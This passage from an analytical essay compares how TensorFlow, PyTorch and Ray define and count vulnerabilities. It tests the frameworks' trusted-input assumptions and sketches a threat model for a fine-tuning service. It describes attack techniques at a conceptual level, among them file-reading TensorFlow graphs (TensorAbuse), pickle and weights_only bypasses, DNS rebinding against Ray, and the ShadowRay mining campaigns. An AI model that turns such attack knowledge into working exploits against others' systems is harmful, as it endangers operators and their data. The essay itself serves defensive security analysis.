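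| An assertion failure stops the process during such a call | vulnerability | not a vulnerability |
| A malformed video corrupts memory in a decoder | probably a vulnerability | not a vulnerability, because video isn't a safe format |
| An outsider's PNG picture lets them take over a process running a normal model | vulnerability | vulnerability |
| An operator asks for more memory than the machine has and returns an error | not a vulnerability | not a vulnerability |

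Reporting a flaw also became harder. Under both policies, reporters are asked to explain who could exploit the flaw and what they would gain. They could once send a short program that crashed a kernel, but for memory corruption that a model can trigger, the present policy also requires a working exploit against one of the models that Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes on TensorFlow Hub. Nobody appears to have published such an attack for any TensorFlow kernel.

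TensorFlow changed its definition of a vulnerability between March 2023 and May 2024. Its last batch of advisories, from late March 2023, still follows the old definition. One covers a null dereference that occurs when a program calls `tf.raw_ops.Print` with the parameter `summarize` set to zero, which an outsider would hardly ever control. By May 2024, the code-analysis site Code Climate had a copy of the new text.

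### Why the list stops

The list could stop after March 2023 because of the new definition, because reporters lost interest, or because the code improved, and each cause would leave different evidence.

Developers kept finding faults of the old kind, so better code alone doesn't explain the drop in published vulnerabilities. *Safety CLI Team Uncovers Unpublished Vulnerability in TensorFlow* (Birney, 2025) describes an integer overflow in the function `array_ops.upper_bound` that could crash the process. TensorFlow's developers fixed it on May 30, 2023, two months after the last batch, and had already reserved a CVE number, but they didn't publish the entry. Analysts at Safety, a company that sells a vulnerability scanner, noticed the fix in the release notes and wrote to the developers. The entry appeared in July 2024, fourteen months after the fix, and is the one stack.watch counts for that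 year. TensorFlow's own list still doesn't have it. *GPU-Fuzz* also found new bugs in TensorFlow's operators as late as 2026.

Some reporters remained interested in TensorFlow. Its page on Huntr, the bug bounty platform, has 17 reports dated from March 2023 to June 2025, none with a CVE number. They are labelled "informative", "not applicable", "invalid", "spam" or "self closed". Eight describe crashes or out-of-bounds reads much like those that fill the 2021 list, such as a null dereference in `split_v` and a floating point exception in `BatchMatMul`. The one older report on the page, from February 2022, concerned an insecure temporary file, and its finder received $75 and a CVE number.

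This evidence is limited because a label on a closed report doesn't show whether the fault was real, and because 17 reports in over two years is far below the pace of 2021. Researchers may have sent other reports to Google privately, or stopped submitting them after learning that Google no longer accepted them. Two of the Huntr reports, both for crashes in operators, are marked "not applicable" and dated March 31, 2023, a week after the last batch. Either the developers had begun to apply a narrower rule before they wrote it down, or the reporters had used the wrong channel.

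The two parts of the decline probably have different causes. The old definition still applied until March 2023, so the fall up to then must come from reporters moving on and from faults that the developers had already repaired. Even that fall was smaller than it looks, since four batches of 20 would have made 80 advisories in 2023. The drop from 20 per release to none is too sudden for better code to explain, and it fits a decision to stop publishing faults of this kind. The present definition can't fully explain the drop unless the developers applied it early, but they could hardly have continued the old list under it.

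### What PyTorch excludes and what outsiders file anyway

PyTorch's developers don't count any of the topics under the heading "Using Pytorch Securely" as vulnerabilities. These topics are untrusted models, untrusted inputs during training and prediction, data privacy, and the distributed features. Taken literally, this exclusion is broader than TensorFlow's, which still counts a flaw as a vulnerability if an untrusted PNG can trigger it in a trusted model. In practice, PyTorch's developers have accepted some reports that seem to fall under the exclusion, including both bypasses of `weights_only`.

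PyTorch's developers have never published a numbered list like TensorFlow's, so the public record depends more on outsiders. Anyone can request a CVE number from an organisation that issues them, and the framework's developers need not agree. Most of the 2025 entries seem to have arisen this way.

One group of vulnerabilities published in spring 2025 concerns memory corruption. One of them, CVE-2025-3001, is in `torch.lstm_cell`, which performs one step of a long short-term memory network, an older design for processing sequences. AVID (2026), a public database of flaws in AI systems, traces the entry to an issue on PyTorch's GitHub page and a submission to VulDB, a vulnerability database that assigns CVE numbers. The description calls the flaw "critical", but OSV's *PYSEC-2025-195* (2025) gives it a score of 4.8 out of 10, assuming an attacker who already has an account on the machine. OSV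 lists 2.6.0 as the last affected version, but that is also the only version in the description, so it may just be the one the reporter tested.

The entry for `torch.jit.script`, which compiles Python functions into TorchScript, is similar. Its text again uses the word "critical", but OSV's *GHSA-rrmf-rvhw-rf47* (2025) scores the flaw 5.3 under one version of the formula and 1.9 under another. Watchstack, a vulnerability tracker, reproduces the entry for `mkldnn_max_pool2d`, the pooling crash whose existence is "still doubted". The only reason given for the doubt is that PyTorch's security policy warns against unknown models. The crash may be real, and the dispute is over whether to call it a vulnerability.

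On September 25, 2025 at least six more PyTorch entries appeared, and four of them report only wrong or inconsistent results, with no crash:

- `PairwiseDistance`, which measures how far apart two vectors are, returns incorrect results in one setting.
- `FractionalMaxPool2d` gives inconsistent results when a program uses `torch.compile`, PyTorch's compiler.
- `bitwise_right_shift` gives wrong output for some out-of-range shift amounts.
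- A compiled version of dropout, which randomly zeroes values during training, doesn't fully match the ordinary one.

The dropout entry lists every version before 3.7.0 as affected. PyTorch was still at 2.14 a year later, so the author probably meant 2.7.0, and a scanner that uses the number as written will flag every PyTorch release so far. TensorFlow received an entry of the same kind that day, for random results from a compiled `Embedding` layer. Stack.watch lists its weakness type as "Embedded Malicious Code", apparently through confusion over the word "embedding".

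A wrong result can spoil months of research, but an attacker gains from one only if they can decide when it happens and somebody acts on it. PyTorch's developers had closed over 20,000 ordinary issues by January 2023, and many of the underlying mistakes could presumably have received CVE numbers by the same reasoning. The jump from 3 entries in 2024 to 16 in 2025 therefore reflects a few people's decision to request numbers. The 16 is also uncertain, because Corgea's page lists 24 different CVE numbers that begin with 2025.

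### Two earlier attempts to count

In 2017 Xiao and colleagues looked for flaws in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, mainly by fuzzing, and obtained 15 CVE numbers. All 15 were for flaws in third-party code, although the paper is often read as a study of framework flaws. The paper's table lists eleven in OpenCV, an image-processing library, and the others in NumPy, two image-format libraries and a Python module for reading WAV files. The most serious attack also went through OpenCV, and used a crafted picture to give the researchers a remote shell via one of Caffe's sample programs.

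The researchers attributed their few kernel findings to how a standard fuzzer works. It keeps an input if that input makes the program take a new path through the code. Almost every picture takes the same path through an image classifier, because all pictures go through the same layers, so the fuzzer has nothing to guide its next input. The researchers predicted that the fuzzer would miss simple errors such as division by zero. Four years later, TensorFlow's list had 46 faults of roughly this kind in a single year. The kernels had hardly become worse in the meantime, but more researchers had started calling operators directly with odd arguments.

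*On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the much larger count. The study covers TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe up to January 10, 2023.

1. They collected the 443 official CVE entries for the five projects.
2. They searched the projects' accepted code changes for words such as "crash", "overflow", "fatal", "validation" and "permission", and tuned the list of words on TensorFlow's advisories.
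3. Two of the researchers read each match separately and decided whether it was a vulnerability. Their labels agreed closely, with a score of 0.895 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

This gave 3,049 vulnerabilities. The largest group, with 950, involves poor control of resources such as tensors, memory and pointers, and includes missing shape checks. Another 418 are calculation errors.

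The method finds faults that developers repaired without an advisory, which are missing from the official record. But the researchers define vulnerabilities broadly. Their examples include a Keras change that prevents division by zero in batch normalisation, and a PyTorch job that runs out of memory because its GPUs differ in power. Most developers would call both of these bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Close agreement between two readers doesn't show that the definition is a good one.

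The search terms may also match TensorFlow's pull requests (proposed code changes) more readily than PyTorch's. The search matched 1,950 of TensorFlow's 22,484 pull requests, or about 9%, but only 286 of PyTorch's 62,215, or less than 0.5%. The gap is probably due in part to differences in how each team describes and merges its changes.

Lai and colleagues also describe an "exponential growth" in TensorFlow's vulnerabilities, from 34 in 2020 to 243 in 2021 and 407 by January 2023. However, the first figure covers a single year, while the other two are running totals. The yearly counts on stack.watch are 7 for 2019, 35 for 2020, 201 for 2021 and 164 for 2022, which add up to 243 through 2021 and 407 through 2022. The yearly count therefore rose steeply from 2020 to 2021 and fell in 2022.

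### Which comparisons hold

TensorFlow has far more published vulnerabilities than PyTorch, but the size of the gap depends on the counting method, and it shrinks as the method treats the two frameworks more evenly. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that TensorFlow's code is worse.

| Method | TensorFlow | PyTorch | TensorFlow's count for each one in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official CVE entries to January 2023 | 407 | 1 | 407 |
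| Code changes that Lai and colleagues labelled as fixing vulnerabilities | 2,154 | 217 | 10 |
| Crashes that *IvySyn* reproduced from Python | 86 | 49 | 1.8 |
| The same crashes without assertion failures | 30 | 49 | 0.6 |

The last row reverses the order, because all the assertion failures were TensorFlow's. This shows that the official ratio of 407 to 1 is useless for comparing the frameworks' code. JAX's nearly empty record is no more useful. The reversal doesn't prove that PyTorch's kernels are worse, since the number of kernels tested in each framework also matters.

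Trends over time are just as unreliable when the people reporting vulnerabilities or the definition of a vulnerability changed, as both did for TensorFlow. The totals also can't be used to estimate risk, because they combine crashes that only the victim could cause, faults that a stranger's file could trigger, and wrong results from a distance function.

The mix of faults that one tool finds in one search is informative, and the number of published faults is useful as a minimum. At least 108 published faults affect TensorFlow 2.4.0 and are fixed in 2.5.0, so anyone still running 2.4.0 has a good reason to upgrade, even though most of the 108 would be hard for an outsider to reach. The same reasoning works for each release up to 2.12.0, where the list ends. The list doesn't help in choosing between later releases, such as 2.13.0 and 2.18.0, because TensorFlow's developers have kept fixing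 faults without adding any to it.

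## The trusted-inputs assumption, premise by premise

TensorFlow's and PyTorch's developers have similar reasons for not treating most kernel faults and open ports as vulnerabilities. Neither security policy sets out the reasoning step by step, but the strongest version of it has four premises.

1. A model is a program, so running an untrusted model is running untrusted code.
2. A kernel gets its arguments from that program, so anyone who can trigger a kernel fault can already run code.
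3. Only trusted machines can connect to the framework's ports.
4. Anyone who has to handle untrusted models or data can do so in a sandbox.

If all four premises are true, most of the published faults are ordinary bugs that inconvenience users but are of no use to an attacker.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains that Ray, the company's framework for spreading Python work over many machines, exists to run code that its users submit. Someone who runs code through a bug in Ray's web dashboard could have submitted the same code openly, so the bug gives them "no additional privilege". A fair test for any flaw is whether it lets someone do something they couldn't do before.

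### Whether a model is a program

The premise that a model is code is literally true of a TensorFlow graph. HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023) describes graphs that read files, wrote files and listed folders using only TensorFlow's own operations for those tasks. One graph returned the contents of a private file as its output. Many services return only a label, so the researchers also built an image classifier that leaked a file one byte at a time when it received particular pictures. Google replied that the report wasn't severe enough to track as a security bug and recommended running untrusted models in a sandbox.

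In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 1,083 functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0 that become part of the saved model file, unlike those that work only in a live Python script. They used a language model to sort these functions by capability, such as file access and network messaging, and combined 20 of them into attacks called TensorAbuse. The attacks leaked a file, exposed the victim's IP address, ran arbitrary code and opened a command shell. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the scanner ModelScan detected none of them.

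TensorAbuse doesn't depend on a memory fault or a missing check, so TensorFlow's developers could stop it only by restricting functions that legitimate models may also use. Looking for suspicious functions also has limits. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, a follow-up from January 2026, notes that operations such as ReadFile are a conspicuous warning sign and explores the less obvious capabilities of other functions. The system-call monitor that Digregorio and colleagues built did catch the four TensorAbuse attacks, because it records what a model does to the machine, however the file encodes it.

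The premise is weak because people use the word "model" for files that aren't programs. A safetensors file, for example, holds numbers and no operations. PyTorch's own developers recommend distributing weights and Python code separately, which would be pointless if weights alone were as dangerous as code. They could reply that somebody still has to supply the code. Digregorio and colleagues point out that sharing only weights moves the trust to the model's architecture, custom layers and preprocessing code. But a user who already has that code from a reliable source and downloads only new weights is not running a stranger's program.

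Many users also don't know that the premise applies to them. The Zafran Labs researchers who found the Diffusers flaws wrote that people frequently treat files from AI repositories as "passive data", according to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026). Settings such as `weights_only` and `safe_mode` encourage this belief because they are meant to load an untrusted file without running code from it.

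### Whether a kernel fault gives an attacker anything new

The answer depends on what the attacker is allowed to supply.

| What the attacker supplies | Can they already run code? | What a kernel memory fault adds |
|---|---|---|
| A graph, or a Python script | yes | nothing |
| Weights, to a loader that refuses code | no | a possible route to code execution |
| Arrays or media files, to a trusted model | no | a crash, or a possible route to code execution |
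| Plain text, to a trusted tokenizer | no | very little, because the text can't produce an out-of-range index |

The premise is right about the first row, which covers most of TensorFlow's advisories, including the `MaxPool3DGradGrad` overflow.

The premise is wrong about someone who can supply weights but no code. PyTorch's restricted unpickler stops such a person from calling functions, but a memory fault such as CVE-2026-24747 can restore that ability. The fault is still less useful to an attacker than CVE-2025-32434, the earlier route around the unpickler, because an attacker who corrupts memory has to work out what lies next to the damaged block. CISA rated the possible technical impact of both flaws as "total", but according to GCVE's copies of the entries, it considered only the earlier one automatable.

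The premise also fails for data files, such as the empty scan that can crash `Conv3DTranspose`, because someone who uploads a file may have no other access to the machine.

TensorFlow's developers partly concede this in their exception for benign production models. For the remaining cases, they reply that requiring an exploit against one of Alphabet's models filters out reports of crashes that no outsider could cause. But the requirement also excludes some faults that outsiders can trigger. A hospital may run a benign model that uses a layer none of Alphabet's models contain. A fault that strangers can trigger in that model matters to the hospital, but a researcher who can demonstrate it only there doesn't meet the requirement. Asking which argument comes from data, and who supplies the data, would separate the cases better without requiring an exploit.

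### Whether only trusted machines reach the ports

The best evidence on this premise comes from Ray, because its developers rely on the same assumption as PyTorch's developers and attackers have tested that assumption for three years.

Ray's dashboard accepts jobs over HTTP, and a job can be any command. In late 2023 researchers published five CVE entries for Ray. Anyscale's developers fixed four and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, the lack of a login. They held that the security boundary lies outside the cluster, so the operator has to keep untrusted machines away. They had considered adding a login but feared that users "would put too much trust" in it and neglect the network.

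Many users left the network unsecured anyway. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes a campaign that the company named ShadowRay, in which attackers submitted jobs to Ray servers on the open internet, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. The earliest sign of an attack dates from September 5, 2023, before the CVE entries existed. Oligo's researchers blame ready-made deployment files that set the dashboard to listen on every network interface. The specialists they asked hadn't heard of the job interface or the CVE, and many scanners skip disputed CVE entries.

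In November 2025 the company's researchers found a new campaign. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports over 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The figure is an upper limit on real victims, because it includes decoys that security researchers run to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. The attackers used Ray as its developers intended, submitting a job and asking Ray's scheduler to run it on every machine in the cluster. They limited their mining software to about 60% of the processors to avoid notice.

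CVE-2025-62593 shows that following Ray's documentation may not be enough to prevent an attack. A developer who runs Ray on her own computer or inside a company network, with no port open to the internet, can be attacked when she visits a malicious web page or sees a malicious advertisement. The attacker uses DNS rebinding to make the page's web address point to the machine that runs Ray, so her browser sends the page's requests there. Ray's developers had tried to block requests from browsers by rejecting any that carried a browser's usual identifying label, but Firefox and Safari let a page change the label. According to OSV's *Ray is vulnerable to Critical RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025), the attacker can then run commands on her computer or on Ray machines elsewhere in the private network.

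Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on August 17, 2026, and gave federal agencies until August 20 to patch Ray or stop using it. Ray 2.52.0 also added token-based login, which is off by default. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* mentions this option but still marks the CVE as disputed.

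This evidence applies only partly to PyTorch and TensorFlow. A Ray dashboard runs for months on a well-known port, so attackers can find it by scanning, whereas PyTorch's ports are open only while a job runs. PyTorch's store and RPC layer also use their own message formats, which a web page can't easily imitate, and TensorFlow's server uses gRPC. Horovod's rendezvous server is more like Ray because it accepts HTTP. No comparable count of exposed PyTorch jobs seems to exist.

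Two problems do carry over from Ray. Operators often fail to keep private ports private, and a firewall doesn't stop a request that starts inside it. "Only trusted machines reach the ports" is an instruction to the operator, but PyTorch's and TensorFlow's developers treat it as a description of the network. The evidence from Ray suggests that this description is often false.

### What a sandbox protects

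A sandbox keeps a hostile process away from the rest of the computer, but it doesn't protect what the operator puts inside it, and a training process needs the model's weights and training data inside. PyTorch's developers acknowledge this in their security policy, which advises against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model "even if" it runs in a sandbox.

Oligo's researchers found that the first ShadowRay attackers could take models, database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and access to cloud accounts from Ray clusters. They could also take Hugging Face tokens, which would let them overwrite a company's published models and so reach everyone who downloads them. Many of the clusters ran with full administrator rights.

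A training process doesn't need passwords or an internet connection if it works from a read-only copy of its data, saves its results to one folder, and leaves a separate program to upload them. An attacker who took over the process could then reach only one model and one dataset, though these may still be the most valuable things the company owns.

The strength of the sandbox matters too. The usual sandbox is a container, which has its own files and processes but shares the host's operating system kernel (unrelated to a framework's kernels). A flaw in that kernel can let a process escape. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated search of Linux in October produced 948 working exploits that turn limited access into full control of the machine, at about $1,279 each. OpenAI tested them on ordinary desktop Linux and is reporting the bugs so that developers can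 fix them. A well-configured container blocks many of the system calls such exploits use, so probably far fewer would work from inside one. Even so, a container is a weak barrier around a stranger's code, and a virtual machine, which runs its own copy of the operating system, is a stronger one.

GPUs make isolation harder. TensorFlow's developers warn that one process may be able to infer another's data by observing a shared GPU, and that a hardware fault could let an attacker leave malicious code behind on it. Workers in a large training job also have to exchange gradients, so the isolation boundary has to surround the whole job. It therefore doesn't protect the other workers from one that an attacker has compromised.

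In the premise's defence, sandboxes work well for the use the developers probably had in mind. Someone who wants to try an unknown model can start a virtual machine with no secrets and no network, run the model, and delete the machine. HiddenLayer's researchers doubted in 2023 that everyone would do this. Sandboxing doesn't help a company whose own training run reads untrusted files, because the things worth protecting are already in the sandbox.

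### Attacks on real victims

No public report seems to describe an attack on a real victim through a flaw in the core of TensorFlow, PyTorch or JAX, though attackers should have used some of these flaws by now if they were as dangerous as their severity scores suggest. The best public record of exploited flaws is CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. In June 2026 it still contained none of the TensorFlow entries on *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* and none of the 56 PyTorch entries that Watchstack tracked. JAX has almost no published flaws that could appear there.

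The known attacks are on the software around the frameworks, such as Ray and MONAI Label, a tool for medical images. *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to find and exploit a flaw in MONAI Label and gained full control of a university's server. No fixed version was available in November. Attackers have also put code into pickle checkpoints, as the ByteDance intern did, but pickle runs such code by design.

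This record fits the developers' view that kernel faults are of little use to an attacker. Submitting a job to an open Ray server takes one request, while exploiting a kernel fault takes weeks of work on one version of one program. But the record has gaps. CISA lists only flaws with a CVE number, and two of the three entries for PyTorch's RPC layer no longer have one, so attacks through that layer could go unlisted. An operator whose job crashes on a strange file will usually restart it without suspecting an attack. The effort needed to find and exploit memory faults is also falling quickly, as OpenAI's search of Linux shows, so the absence of recorded attacks up to 2026 is weak evidence about the next few years.

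### A service that fine-tunes on customers' text

Suppose a company owns a language model and fine-tunes it for customers. A customer uploads a text file of examples, and may also upload a LoRA adapter from an earlier run to continue training it. The company's staff wrote the training script. Each machine runs several customers' jobs, and each customer downloads a new adapter when their job finishes.

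The customer controls the text, everything in the adapter upload and perhaps a few settings, but can't choose operators or send Python code. Given these limits, the kinds of flaw can be grouped as follows.

| Kind of flaw | Can a customer trigger it? | Control that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel faults that need a direct call, as in `AvgPool3DGrad` | no, because the company's script makes the calls | none needed |
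| Kernel faults caused by shapes or indices in the input | yes, through a misshapen adapter or an empty example | compare every shape with the company's model, use the company's tokenizer, reject empty examples |
| Code in a pickled adapter | yes | accept only safetensors |
| Memory faults in weights-only loading | yes, if the service accepts pickle at all | accept only safetensors |
| Configuration that names code | yes, if the loader reads the customer's configuration | ignore the upload's configuration and write a new one |
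| RPC and rendezvous ports that accept any caller | only after taking over a job | a separate network for each job |
| Faults in image, video and PDF decoders | no, because the service accepts only text | refuse every other file type |
| Oversized requests | yes | limits on rank, file size and number of examples |

Hundreds of TensorFlow's advisories fall into the first row. A company that scanned its software and worked through the results in order of severity could spend months on faults that no customer can trigger, while its loader still accepted pickled adapters.

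The adapter is the most dangerous input but also the easiest to check, because the company knows what a valid one looks like. Suppose the service allows rank 16 and adapts two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. Each adapted matrix adds 131,072 parameters, or 524,288 bytes in 32-bit floats, so all 64 take 33,554,432 bytes. The service can reject a file whose tensor data has any other length, then check each tensor's name, number type and shape against its own list before copying any data to a GPU. The customer still chooses the values, but the script only multiplies by them and never uses them as indices.

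The company should also accept a single file rather than the name of a repository or folder, because a loader might use that name to fetch other files, as LLaMA-Factory did.

These checks could contain mistakes, so each customer's job should run in its own virtual machine, with no passwords and no access to other customers' files. A crash then ends only the job that caused it. The virtual machine still has to contain the company's model, and the customer receives a file from it at the end. An attacker who took over the job could fill that file with pieces of the model instead of a trained adapter. A model with 7 billion two-byte parameters takes up 14 GB, so stealing it at 33.6 MB per job would take 418 jobs. That is slow enough to notice, provided the service limits the size of outgoing files as strictly as that of incoming files.

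Two common extensions to the service would change the analysis. If it accepted pictures, every customer could send input to an image decoder, and the company would need a separate, isolated job to decode the pictures. If it accepted whole models with their own code, customers would be running programs on the company's machines. No check on the upload would be enough, and the virtual machine would be the main defence.
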